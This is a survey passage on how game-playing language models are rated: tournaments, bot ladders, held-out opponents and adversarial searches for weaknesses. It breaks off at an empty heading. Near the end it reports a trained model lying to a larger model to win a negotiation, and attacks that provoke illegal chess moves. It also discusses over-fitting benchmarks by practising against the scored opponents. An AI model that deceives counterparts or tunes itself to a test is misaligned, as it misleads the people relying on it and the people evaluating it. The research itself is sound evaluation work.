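By November 2026 the platform had 39 models and ten games, and playing every pairing to its full allotment would have cost about $3.8 million. Plomecka and colleagues spent $1.4 million on 147,015 matches by cutting one-sided pairings short. After each batch of results, their program calculates a confidence level for which of two models is stronger. Once this exceeds 95%, the program starts to reduce the pair's remaining matches. Pairs within 40 rating points of each other used 96% of their allotment, while pairs at least 500 points apart used 16%.

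They tested this by replaying recorded games from a complete chess round-robin between 18 models. The program used 24% of the games on average and ranked 98.9% of the pairs of models in the same order as the full tournament did, compared with 97.9% when the same number of games was spread evenly. However, its ratings were no closer to those of the full tournament than the ratings from even spreading.

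Gemini 4 Carbon leads the November ranking with 424 points, followed by Gemini 4 Argon (361), Claude Fable 5.2 (356), GPT-6 Astra (313) and GPT-5.5 (284). Carbon's 63-point lead over Argon means an expected score of about 59% against it, averaged over very different games. Carbon is first in six of the nine games it played, second in two and last in Dots and Boxes.

The missing tenth game is poker. The poker results date from early October, before any of the top three models had played it, and Astra leads the poker table. Adding poker is unlikely to change the top of the overall ranking much, because removing any single game from the calculation leaves the same four models in the top four places.

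Combining ten games into one number requires a decision about how much each counts. The official ranking gives each game equal weight in a single Bradley–Terry fit. Plomecka and colleagues compared it with six other rules:

| Rule | Pairs of models in a different order (of 741) | Largest change in rank |
|---|---|---|
| Each match counts once | 20 | 5 |
| Each pair of models counts equally | 22 | 4 |
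| Average predicted win probability per game | 22 | 3 |
| Average rank per game | 23 | 4 |
| Each category of game counts equally | 30 | 4 |
| Average actual win rate per game | 31 | 4 |

About 3–4% of model pairs change order depending on the weighting rule. The top four models are the same under every rule except equal weight for categories, which moves GPT-5.5 up to fourth and Astra down to fifth. Counting each match once changes the ranking least, which is a little surprising because poker and Bargaining, a negotiation game, account for 40% of the matches.

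So the ranking does not depend much on which of these seven rules is used. But all seven reward average success against the same 39 models. None resembles Nash averaging or the other equilibrium methods, which can weight opponents very differently, so the comparison tests how games are weighted much more than how opponents are weighted.

The weighting of opponents affects the ratings. Plomecka and colleagues simulated removing each model and adding it back, with matches concentrated even more on close opponents than in the real schedule. The ratings of the top three ended 61 to 71 points below their official values. Each model has a single rating across ten games in which its strength varies, so the best-fitting rating depends on the mix of matches. Lopsided wins raise a top model's rating, and close contests move it towards the middle. A gap of 60 points between two models is therefore hard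 to interpret if their schedules differed.

The tournament is also incomplete. The platform retired six models in early October, and 293 of the 6,972 possible combinations of model pair and game were never played. Carbon, for instance, has never played any of the six retired models.

### Claude Opus 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol

In the first release of this leaderboard, with 23 models, Claude Opus 5 had 247.0 points and GPT-5.6 Sol had 243.3, close enough to seem equal. By November the gap had grown to 26 points. Plomecka and colleagues examined the 378 matches between the two. The table adds the gap between their November ratings in each game and shows which model wrote more reasoning per turn. The ratings are based on results against the whole pool.

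| Game | Opus wins – draws – Sol wins | Rating gap (Opus minus Sol) | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four in a Row | 8–0–2 | +333 | Opus, 2.1 times |
| Lines of Action | 14–1–3 | +299 | Opus, 1.7 times |
| Checkers | 4–0–0 | +284 | Opus, 2.9 times |
| Dots and Boxes | 28–0–8 | +143 | Opus, 2.8 times |
| Dark Hex | 25–0–15 | −2 | Opus, 3.0 times |
| Coin Game | 7–26–7 | −10 | Opus, 3.0 times |
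| Poker | 82–0–118 | −42 | Sol, 2.2 times |
| Bargaining | 2–12–8 | −65 | Sol, 2.1 times |
| Chess | 0–0–8 | −442 | Opus, 1.1 times |

Opus and Sol nearly tied overall because large differences in individual games offset each other. Opus won 54 of 68 matches in the four board games at the top of the table, and Sol won at chess, poker and Bargaining. The choice of games affects the result here in the same way as the choice of opponents. More board games would have put Opus well ahead, and more negotiation would have favoured Sol.

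Plomecka and colleagues interpret the pattern as a difference in skills. Fifteen AI researchers had rated how much each game demands of six abilities, and Opus does better in games that require planning and spatial reasoning, while Sol does better in those that require reasoning about hidden information and other players' intentions. Chess is a serious exception, because the raters gave it the highest planning score of all ten games, 4.93 out of 5, yet Sol won all eight matches and the rating gap was the largest of any game. Dark Hex, in which players can't see each other's moves, doesn't fit well either, since Opus won 25 of the 40 matches.

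The cause may be specific to chess. The bottom four models in the chess table are all older Claude models, including the one that made many notation errors in Pleiss and colleagues' experiment. The newer Claude Fable 5.2 ranks eighth, so the problem has become much smaller.

The amount of reasoning might also explain the results. In seven of the nine games, the model that wrote more reasoning won more matches. Sol might play checkers well if it reasoned for longer. Running both models with the same amount of reasoning would help separate skill from reasoning length, although users who can't control how long a model reasons may not need the distinction.

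### Opponents outside the tournament

A round-robin covers every pairing only among the agents that entered. A new agent adds a column to the payoff table, and the existing results do not limit the values in that column. However, they show how unusual those values would have to be to change the ranking.

In the poker tournament, o3 finished second, ahead of Grok 4 by an average of 2.6 big blinds per 100 hands against each of nine opponents, or 23 in total. If a tenth opponent lost 24 more per 100 hands to Grok 4 than to o3, Grok 4 would take second place. A difference of that size is plausible, since GPT-5 mini lost an average of 95 per pairing. A second copy of GPT-5 mini would be enough if Grok 4 already wins that much more from it than o3 does. GPT-5.2's first place is much safer, because a new opponent would have to lose about 152 more per 100 hands to o3, the nearest challenger, than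 to GPT-5.2.

This kind of calculation covers one additional player. It doesn't help with weaknesses that the whole field shares, because a mistake that every entrant makes and none can punish doesn't show up in the results. These fields are quite uniform. Every ranked entrant is a general-purpose language model, and in November all 39 came from four companies. The pilot's chess players all preferred the same opening when free to choose, so they may well share weaknesses too.

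A perfect record also depends on the opponents. GPT-5.2 beat all nine of its poker opponents while folding its big blind to only 8% of raises. That worked against players who raised with most of their hands. A patient opponent who raised only with strong cards might have made it expensive, but the most cautious player in the tournament, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, lost money partly for reasons other than its caution. Superhuman poker programs have existed since the 2010s, but none took part.

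## Tests against fixed, graded and held-out opponents

An evaluator can choose the opponents instead of leaving the pool to whichever models entered. These opponents are usually ordinary game programs, or bots. They cost little to run, they don't change, and no company can withdraw them the way it withdraws an old language model.

### Ranked game programs in BotzoneBench

*BotzoneBench* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) takes its opponents from Botzone, a platform where users have entered more than 200,000 bots. It covers eight games: tic-tac-toe, Gomoku (five in a row), Ataxx, Reversi, chess, two-player poker, mahjong and the card game Fight the Landlord. Each game's bots are grouped into levels of increasing strength. The level 0 bot plays random legal moves, and bots at each higher level usually win 70–90% of their games against bots one level down. Where Botzone has enough bots, a level contains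 four, preferably built by different methods such as hand-written rules, search and machine learning.

A model moves up a level when it wins at least half of its games, not counting draws. At the level where it stops, its "progress" is twice its win rate. In Reversi, for example, Gemini 3 Pro Preview won 12 games and lost 20 at level 4. That is a win rate of 37.5%, so it scored level 4 with 75% progress.

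A ladder of fixed opponents saves money mainly by requiring fewer pairings. A round-robin of 39 models has 741 pairings per game, and a 40th model adds 39 more. On a ladder with six levels, 39 models need at most 234 pairings per game, and a 40th adds at most six. The number of pairings grows in proportion to the number of models, not its square. Each match also requires paying for only one language model, and adding a model doesn't change earlier scores.

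Li and colleagues tested five leading models of the time and three smaller ones. Gemini 3 Pro Preview got furthest in every game except chess, often by two levels. In Reversi, a small tournament between four of the models had the same top two as the ladder.

The chess and poker ladders worked less well. All five leading models easily beat the random chess player, but four then lost all 32 games to the level 1 bot, so their scores only place them somewhere between random play and that bot. GPT-5.2 won three games against the same bot, lost one and drew 28. Because draws don't count, this record took it to level 2, where it lost every game. In Game Arena's chess tournament, Gemini 3 Pro Preview had been 392 points ahead of GPT-5.2. The two tests used different prompts as well as different opponents, so we can't tell which difference reversed the order.

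In poker, the levels hardly separated the models at all. The table shows wins, draws and losses.

| Opponent | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 (random) | 13–0–3 | 10–0–6 | 8–0–8 |
| Level 1 | 32–4–28 | 30–2–32 | 34–0–30 |
| Level 2 | 32–0–32 | – | 30–0–34 |
| Level 3 | 32–2–30 | – | – |

Gemini reached the top of the ladder and GPT-5.2 stopped at level 1, but they were only two wins apart at that level, and DeepSeek won more matches than either. A model with an even chance against every bot would pass levels 1 to 3 about one time in six. Each match lasts only 20 hands, so luck decides many matches. Game Arena's 180,000 hands per model are much better evidence, and GPT-5.2 came first there while Gemini lost money.

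Li and colleagues acknowledge that the gaps between their chess bots are too large and that Botzone has few strong poker bots. They also warn that levels are not comparable between games, so level 4 in Reversi doesn't represent the same skill as level 4 in Fight the Landlord.

### Practising against the scored opponents in StarSkirmish

In *StarSkirmish Bench* (McPheeters, 2026), each language model has one hour to write a C++ program that plays StarCraft: Brood War. During that hour, it can run practice games against existing bots. Both sides always play the same one of the game's three races.

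The September version was a round-robin with 62 entrants: 50 programs by ten language models, nine competitive bots by human programmers and three simple demonstration bots. Elo ratings fitted to all the games gave each model an expected win rate against the 12 existing bots. The final score rescaled this win rate so that the weakest demonstration bot scored 0 and Stardust, the strongest human-written bot, scored 100.

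*StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) followed in October with a simpler design. Each model's programs now play the same 13 bots, rather than one another, with 18 games against each bot. Ten of the bots are competitive ones written by humans. The score is the plain win rate. A new model can therefore be added without replaying earlier games. Scores from the two versions are not comparable because the harness and the reasoning settings also changed.

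GPT-6 Astra ranked first among nine models in October, but its five programs won only about 19 of 270 games (7%) against the three strongest bots. This roster can therefore still measure a lot of improvement.

The best predictor of a model's score was the number of practice games it played against the seven strongest bots. All 13 scored bots were available for practice, so the benchmark has no held-out opponents (opponents that the agent and its developers could not practise against). A high score could come from general skill at writing StarCraft programs or from preparation for these particular bots.

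Preparation may not explain everything. If a simple trick beat the strongest bots, some model would probably have found it and won more than 7% of the games. The correlation also covers only nine models, and better models may be better at choosing practice opponents. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 37, level with the models in third and fourth place, after practising almost entirely against weaker bots. However, the score is an average over the whole roster, so a model could gain a lot by tuning its program to how the six mid-ranked bots play.

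The September version had a partial safeguard because 45 of each program's 61 opponents were written by other language models, and no model could practise against those. The October version had a steadier scale but lacked these unfamiliar opponents. McPheeters could have both by letting each model practise against half of the roster and reporting its results against the other half separately.

### Calibrating chess ratings against an engine

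Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues linked their chess ratings to the scale used by CCRL, a group that rates chess engines, by interpolating between the ratings of several Stockfish levels on that scale. For example, if a model scores 70% against a level rated 1500 and 35% against one rated 1750, the Elo formula gives it similar ratings from the two results, about 1647 and 1642.

Testing against graded opponents stops working when a model is much weaker or stronger than every available level. Stockfish has 21 levels, and *Mixture of Masters* (2026) gives the weakest a rating of about 1320. Against that level, a model rated 720 would score an average of 1.2 points in 40 games, and a model rated 520 would score 0.4. Forty games could hardly reveal the difference between the two models, even though a gap of 200 rating points is large.

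Kolasani and colleagues calculate the uncertainty of such ratings from a formula in which each game adds information in proportion to *E*(1 − *E*), where *E* is the expected score. This value is 0.25 for an even match and about 0.01 when the players are 800 points apart, so one even game is as informative as about 25 lopsided ones. Their own solution was to use a different engine, Dragon 1, whose weakest level is rated about 250 and whose levels rise in steps of 125. To save money, they first had each model play against random moves and tested only the most promising ones against the engine. The best result in their 2025 paper was a rating of 758 for OpenAI's o3 at low reasoning effort.

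Extrapolation also assumes that rating leads add up, and they often don't. Stockfish's way of weakening itself adds to this concern. According to *Mixture of Masters*, at low levels it still searches deeply but sometimes deliberately chooses inferior moves. A model that is good at punishing sudden blunders might do better against such an opponent than against a person with the same rating.

The engine ratings are approximate too. When Stockfish's programmers added an Elo setting in 2019, they tied its scale to a single engine rated about 2000 and called the link to CCRL "a bit weak", according to the notes for the change, reproduced in NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20190714-1247* (2019). Ratings also depend on the time control and the hardware, and ratings with different anchors cannot be compared, according to the Stockfish project's FAQ. For instance, Kolasani and colleagues' 758 is on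 the chess.com scale, so it can't be compared with a CCRL rating.

The number in an engine's name can be very different from its rating. Liu, He and colleagues added Maia-1100, an engine that imitates human players, to their pool of language models. The 1100 refers to players rated around that level, but the researchers put the engine's own rating on human chess platforms at about 1600.

### A population of rock-paper-scissors bots

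Graded bots and engine levels differ mainly in strength, but variety is more important for testing how well an agent adapts. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) uses 43 bots from two programming competitions held in the early 2000s. In each match of 1,000 throws, a player gains a point for each throw won and loses one for each throw lost. Some bots follow a fixed sequence, such as always playing rock or choosing moves from the digits of pi. Others copy, count or try to predict the opponent's moves.

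Random play averages zero against every opponent. To do better, an agent has to exploit a pattern in its opponent's play, which makes its own play more predictable. Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues therefore report both the agent's average winnings over the 43 bots and its loss to the bot that beats it most heavily. Their overall score is the average winnings minus that loss.

They also tested a language model, Chinchilla, by asking it to predict the opponent's next throw and playing whatever beats that. In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated this with the newer but smaller Gemma 3. They also had Gemini 2.5 Pro write programs over 20 rounds, each program intended to beat a mix of the earlier ones, and tested the final mix against the 43 bots.

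| Player | Average winnings | Worst loss | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberg, the best of the 43 bots | 288.2 | 3.7 | 284.5 |
| Chinchilla (70 billion parameters) | 201.0 | 45.8 | 155.2 |
| Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters) | 193.2 | 67.2 | 126.0 |
| Gemini's programs, rewritten after losses | 159.8 | 37.7 | 122.1 |
| Gemini's programs, improved by evolutionary search | 50.5 | 25.2 | 25.4 |
| Random play | 0.0 | 9.3 | −9.3 |

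The programs from the evolutionary search had the smallest worst loss of the four language-model entries but won much less on average. Hennes and colleagues explain that the search concentrated on the strong programs in its own mix, so there was little benefit in learning to exploit weak ones. The worst loss varied a lot between runs, which makes the programs' advantage in safety uncertain, but their average was clearly low. A benchmark that reported only the worst loss or only the average would misrepresent these programs.

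An agent's worst loss is a lower limit on how exploitable it is, because the 43 bots may miss some of its weaknesses. Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues checked this by training eight learning programs against each bot. The bots' worst losses averaged 316 points within the population and 420 against the best of these learners. A closer estimate for a language model would require building a best response to that particular model.

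The same study measured over-fitting directly. A learning program that trained against all the bots won about 220 points per match against them. When it trained against 33 bots and then played the other ten, it won only 120–130. So a little over 40% of its points came from familiarity with its opponents, although it still did far better than random play. If something similar holds for StarCraft programs, the StarSkirmish scores would fall noticeably against new bots.

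The 43 bots are not strictly held out for current language models. Their code has been public for years, so Gemini may have seen it in training even though Hennes and colleagues left it out of the prompts.

Researchers can also use a fixed set of bots to compare models with people. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) does this with 15 rock-paper-scissors bots, some of which adapt to the opponent.

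### Unfamiliar partners and rivals in Melting Pot

Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, built a benchmark around unfamiliar opponents. Melting Pot separates a game's rules and map from the other players in it. Agents may train in a game for as long as their developers like, but only with each other. In the test, evaluators fill some of the places with bots the agents have never met. The original version had 21 games and about 85 such tests. Some games are competitive, such as one in which players collect rock, paper or scissors tokens and can watch what a rival is collecting. Others are cooperative or mixed.

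In some tests the new agents are in the majority, which shows whether a few unfamiliar players can disrupt them. In others they are in the minority and have to adjust to how the other players behave.

Training scores were a poor guide to test scores. In two games about coordination, agents trained to maximise the group's total reward did as well in training as agents trained to maximise their own. Against the test bots, the group-reward agents did much worse, because they had only met cooperative players and were easy to exploit.

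Leibo and colleagues also trained some agents directly against the test bots, expecting their scores to be close to the best possible. In several games, these agents lost to agents trained only against each other. Strong opponents are hard to learn from at the start, whereas opponents in self-play improve at the same pace as the learner. Access to the test opponents therefore doesn't always help, which slightly weakens the case against StarSkirmish.

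Melting Pot keeps its opponents fixed, but its scores depend on which agents are compared. In each test, the worst agent gets 0 and the best gets 1, so adding a stronger agent can lower the others' scores.

Researchers have since used the design to test language-model agents. *Hypothetical Minds* (Cross, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) tested an agent that writes down guesses about the other players' strategies and keeps the ones that predict their behaviour well. The agent outperformed other language-model agents in most of 30 Melting Pot tests. Its prompts did not describe the bots' strategies, but the tests were public, so the developers could have known those strategies.

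*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 contest in which 25 teams built agents around the same small model, Gemma 2, for text-based situations such as haggling over prices or organising a strike. The teams developed their agents on public scenarios, and the organisers scored them on 14 scenarios hidden from the teams, with new background players. Only five agents clearly beat a simple baseline.

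Several participants reported much higher scores in development than in the final test. Smith and colleagues suggest over-fitting as a possible cause. The final scenarios may also have been harder, and running the baseline on both sets of scenarios would help separate these explanations. The scenarios mostly reward cooperation, so the results are weak evidence of how large the drop would be in a competitive game.

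### Choosing a pool

The table compares the designs, with model-only tournaments such as Game Arena in the last row.

| Pool | Comparable over time | Saturation | Range of styles | Over-fitting | Cost of a new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded bots (BotzoneBench) | Yes, if the harness stays fixed | When models pass the top level | Up to four bots per level | Possible, since the bots are public | At most one match-up per level |
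| Open roster (StarSkirmish) | Yes, if the harness stays fixed | Far off | 13 bots, one race | Likely, since entrants practise against the scored bots | 13 match-ups for each program |
| Engine levels (Stockfish) | Roughly, within the engine's range | When models pass the top level | One engine with added errors | Possible, since anyone can run the engine | A few match-ups |
| Varied bots (rock-paper-scissors) | Yes | When models match the best bots | Wide | Measurable by leaving some bots out | 43 cheap match-ups |
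| Held-out opponents (Melting Pot, Concordia) | Only until the opponents change | Depends on the bots | As wide as the designers make it | Low until the opponents become known | Low at first, but replacements take work |
| Other models (Game Arena) | Weak without an anchor | Slow, because the opponents improve | Whatever current models do | Possible, since entrants can study rivals' games | Matches against many models, with both sides to pay for |

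The main argument for a model-only pool is that nobody has to supply stronger opponents. Gemini 3 Pro Preview passed the top of the BotzoneBench poker ladder, although far stronger poker programs exist elsewhere, and the chess ladder was too hard for almost every model. In a pool of models, another model is usually close in strength, and close games are the most informative. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues also want games that involve negotiation and deception in ordinary language. Werewolf has no ladder of traditional bots because players have to hold a conversation. Other models are also the right opponents when the aim is to predict how a model will do against them.

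Rating models by playing them against each other has two drawbacks. The scale changes, and similar entrants share blind spots. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues list the turnover of models as an open problem, because a withdrawn model can no longer play newcomers. A frozen group of models can keep the scale fixed, but only while their providers keep them running, a limit that doesn't apply to a bot stored on disk.

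The designs work well together. For a two-player game like chess or poker, an evaluator could rank models in a tournament against each other and also test them against a dozen varied bots, half of them secret. Results against the public bots would show whether models are improving in absolute terms, and a widening gap between results against public and secret bots would be a sign of over-fitting. The evaluator would need to replace the secret bots from time to time and have some old models play both the old and new sets to link the scores. Bots cost almost nothing to run, so they would add little to the cost of a tournament like Game Arena's.

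## Searches for an opponent that beats the agent

Instead of choosing the opponents in advance, an evaluator can hold the agent fixed and search for the opponent that does best against it.

### Computing exploitability

In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the formula for the exploitability of a strategy σ is

ε(σ) = *u*(BR(σ), σ) − *v*

where BR(σ) is the best response to σ, *u* is the opponent's expected payoff and *v* is the value of the game to the opponent.

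Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. A win counts +1 and a loss −1. The opponent's options are worth:

- rock: 0.5 × 0 − 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 = 0
- paper: 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 − 0.25 × 1 = 0.25
- scissors: −0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = −0.25

Paper is the best response. Mixing the three moves can't do better, because a mixture's expected payoff is an average of theirs. The value of the game is zero, so the player's exploitability is 0.25 per game.

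An opponent that exposes an agent's weakness may be a terrible player itself. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, always playing paper has an exploitability of 1. *StratFormer* (2026), a paper on exploiting opponents in poker, warns that a best response becomes risky if it rests on a wrong guess about the opponent. It also notes that some software reports the sum of both players' exploitabilities, which has to be halved before comparing it with published per-player figures.

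In a game with several moves, a program can find the best response by working backwards from the end. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) describes a method whose time and memory grow in proportion to the number of information states, the situations a player can tell apart. Leduc poker, a small game with six cards, has 936 of them. Two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes has about 10¹⁴ decision points, and researchers have calculated exploitability even for that game. When players can choose their bet sizes, the number can exceed 10¹⁶⁰, which is too many for any computer to work through.

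### Why a search gives only a lower bound

In a large game, the evaluator has to use the best opponent a search can find. That opponent's average winnings, like the worst loss against the 43 rock-paper-scissors bots, are only a lower bound on exploitability. If the search finds no opponent that beats the agent, either the agent is hard to beat or the search was poor.

Luck can make even the lower bound on the agent's exploitability too high. The best of 100 candidate opponents in a short trial probably did well partly by luck, so the evaluator should measure its winnings again in fresh games.

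### Local best response in poker

In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, Lisý and Bowling (2016) tested programs from the Annual Computer Poker Competition that were designed to approximate an equilibrium. The top three in 2016 finished within 2.4 big blinds per 100 hands of one another. Such small differences could suggest that all three were close to perfect play.

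The local best response method keeps a probability for each of the 1,326 pairs of private cards the bot might hold. After each action by the bot, it updates these probabilities using the bot's strategy, to which it has full access. It then looks one action ahead, assuming nobody bets again afterwards.

For example, suppose the pot holds 10 chips and local best response is considering a bet of 10. It calculates that the bot will fold 40% of the time and that it will win 45% of the remaining hands. The bet is worth

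0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (0.45 × 20 − 0.55 × 10) = 6.1 chips

If its chance of winning without a bet is 55%, checking is worth 5.5 chips, so it bets.

The table shows how much it won from three of the bots, in big blinds per 100 hands, depending on which bets Lisý and Bowling let it consider.

| Bets considered | Hyperborean 2013 | Slumbot | Act1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (only folding or calling) | 105 | 52 | 41 |
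| 56 sizes, in all four betting rounds | 62 | 76 | 243 |
| Pot-sized or all-in, in the last two rounds | 404 | 402 | 260 |
| 56 sizes, in the last two rounds | 506 | 376 | 330 |

All the competition bots tested were at least four times as exploitable as a player who folds every hand, who loses only 75 per 100 hands. GPT-5 mini did worse than folding even against ordinary opponents, losing 95 per 100 hands in Game Arena's tournament. Lisý and Bowling blame most of the competition bots' weakness on their treating groups of similar hands as if they were the same, a shortcut that made the game small enough to solve.

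The table also shows how much a lower bound depends on the search. With 56 bet sizes from the start, local best response bet too early and won only 62 from Hyperborean. Waiting two rounds raised this to 506. The search did even worse against another bot, which distinguished all hands but whose strategy covered only four actions. When local best response had to use the same four actions, it lost 54 per 100 hands, although an exact best response under that restriction wins 9. With 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds, it won 240.

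Act1 appears to be the least exploitable of the competition bots, yet it lost to Slumbot head to head. The exploitability comparison is tentative because lower bounds can't establish which bot's true exploitability is higher.

### Weak Go players that beat KataGo

The poker bots may have had an obvious flaw that a much stronger program would not have. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time.

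One adversary was trained by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, and when it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict the replies. It could query the network but not read its weights. Training began against early, weak versions of KataGo because an adversary that loses every game learns little.

The first adversary beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. After the researchers added a rule against passing too early, the adversary lost all 1,000 games it played.

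A second search, this time against the patched version of KataGo, found another, more serious weakness. The new adversary lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo often predicted a win with over 99% confidence until a move or so before the capture. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

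This adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats any human, yet amateurs easily beat the adversary. This cycle fits poorly with the spinning-top hypothesis, which suggests that few cycles should involve the very strongest players. An average win rate can also hide this weakness. If KataGo played 40 opponents in a round-robin, losing every game to this one would lower its win rate by only 2.5 percentage points.

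### Defences that worked until the next search

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions where the ring attack was under way, and the original adversary soon stopped winning. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), training new adversaries against each. The second defence alternated between training an attacker and a defender for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's network design with a vision transformer, in case that design caused the weakness.

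| Defence | Positions examined per move by the defender | New adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Training on attack positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Training on attack positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, different adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The adversary in the first row found an entirely new trick. The other four used variations on the ring that would be no harder for a human to handle.

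The defences gave some protection. The adversary that won 81% of its games against the nine-round defender won only 4% when the defender examined 4,096 positions per move. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them. But Tseng and colleagues still beat every defence, in two cases with at most 6% of the computing power that went into the defender.

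Beating an adversary found earlier is weak evidence that an agent is robust. Evaluators have to repeat the search for each new version of the agent, and the result is hard to interpret without knowing how much training the search used. Finding no winning opponent after an afternoon of training is much weaker evidence of robustness than finding none after a year.

### AlphaStar's exploiters

Developers can also put such opponents into the pool during training. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached grandmaster level at StarCraft II in 2019, trained in a league with three kinds of agent. Main agents played against themselves and the rest of the league. Main exploiters trained to beat the current main agents, and league exploiters looked for weaknesses in the league as a whole. Frozen copies of all three kinds stayed in the pool, so the main agents had to keep beating earlier strategies while learning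 to handle new ones.

An exploiter can be useful without being a good all-round player, so a pool that includes exploiters covers attacks that would never appear in a collection of each developer's best entry. Wang and colleagues suggest that training against such a pool may produce more robust agents than ordinary self-play, though it takes more resources. It does not guarantee robustness, because the exploiters come from a limited search.

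League training also does not determine how to rank the resulting agents. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026) reports 1.33 million card games in which the agent with the most total wins was not the one that beat the most opponents. Grok 4's poker results show a similar conflict.

### Searches against language models

Searches of this kind against leading language models seem to be rare, especially in full-size poker or chess. The closest examples from 2025 and 2026 involve smaller games, smaller models or opponents that don't learn.

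*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) tested versions of Llama 3.1 at rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that reads the model's probabilities for its next move and plays the best counter. Each version played 500 games of ten rounds. The 70-billion-parameter version trained to follow instructions won 17% of the rounds and lost 67%, a net loss of 0.50 per round, which makes it at least twice as exploitable as the player who chooses rock half the time. The base model, before that training, had a net loss of 0.15 per round. The instruction-trained version was sometimes almost completely predictable, particularly after a win or a tie.

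These models date from 2024, and a newer model may randomise better. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) reports that a prompting method designed to make a model's choices properly random let it defend itself against ten strong rock-paper-scissors bots. The way a harness turns probabilities into moves could matter just as much. *PokaiTrainer* (2026), which studies a Pokémon-playing agent that is not a language model, tested the same strategy against a local best response while varying how the agent chose its actions. On a payoff scale from −1 to 1, the best response gained an estimated 0.097 per decision when the agent always took its most probable action and 0.0003 when it sampled from its full mixed strategy.

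*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the Go experiments. In its negotiation game, two players repeatedly divide ten coins, which are worth 10 points each to one player and 1 point each to the other. A private rock-paper-scissors hand determines who values them more. The players exchange messages and then say how many coins they want.

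The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-7B against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B, a model about 17 times its size. After roughly 50 training steps, the smaller model began to gain at the larger one's expense. Sometimes it wrote that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get more coins, and GPT-OSS accepted this. A single run against GPT-5 nano gave a similar result.

Both targets used low reasoning effort, which may explain why such a crude lie worked. Repeating the search at high effort would show whether the weakness comes from the model or from the effort setting. The method can also fail to find an exploit. Piche and colleagues trained agents to return cooperation and punish greed, and a learner trained against one of them learned to cooperate.

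*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) used prompts to make sellers beg, insult the buyer or refuse nearly every offer. As the buyer, GPT-5.4 earned almost nothing against one of these sellers, while a much smaller model trained for bargaining still made a clear profit. Testing three hand-written characters is a very small search, so a harder opponent probably exists.

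In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) looked for opponents that provoke illegal moves from 24 small models trained only on records of chess games. Their attacker chose the legal move after which the model gave the highest probability to some illegal reply. One model, trained on ten million random games, made an illegal move in 17% of games when its opponent played the moves the model considered most likely, 67% when its opponent played random moves, and 97% when it faced the attacker.

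These models are far smaller than any in Game Arena, and the attack needs access to their probabilities. But illegal moves can also lose games in Game Arena, so an entrant that learned which positions lead a rival to make them could win by forfeit without playing better chess.

Recent work on poker mostly uses a single strong opponent. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026) offers a commercial program that plays close to equilibrium. GPT-5.5 with a set of written poker skills lost to it by 5.7 big blinds per 100 hands, according to *PokerSkill* (2026). Apart from luck, that loss is a lower bound on the agent's exploitability, but it may be a very loose one. The same program beat Slumbot by 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands, while local best response, a targeted opponent, had beaten Slumbot's 2016 version by about 400. The versions may differ, but a twentyfold gap suggests that an opponent that plays well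 in general can miss most of the exploitability that a targeted one would find.

Cost may explain why nobody seems to have run a targeted search on a leading model in full-size poker. Local best response can need up to 1,326 queries for each bet size it considers, which is practical against a program on disk but expensive against a language model. Training an adversary also takes many games. Game Arena's November tournament cost about $9.50 per match, so 100,000 training games might cost around half a million dollars for the target's side alone, and the target might be replaced before the search finished.

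Searching for an opponent that beats the agent would be practical in small games. In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) recorded nearly 1.2 million decisions by three open-weight models in five small games, including Leduc poker, and compared each decision with an equilibrium strategy. They treated differences from that strategy as deviations rather than losses of value, because a different move can be equally good. In 10 of the 38 combinations of model, game and opponent where the equilibrium action varied, the model's action never changed with the situation. A slight increase in sampling randomness made such rigid play much less common.

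Asking a model for its move 100 times in each of Leduc's 936 situations would take about 94,000 calls, less than a tenth of what they recorded. A program could use the answers to estimate the model's strategy and calculate a best response to it. That best response would then have to be tested in new hands against the model, because it would also exploit accidental patterns in the samples. The method would work only for an agent with no memory of earlier hands.

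### Would anyone find the weakness?

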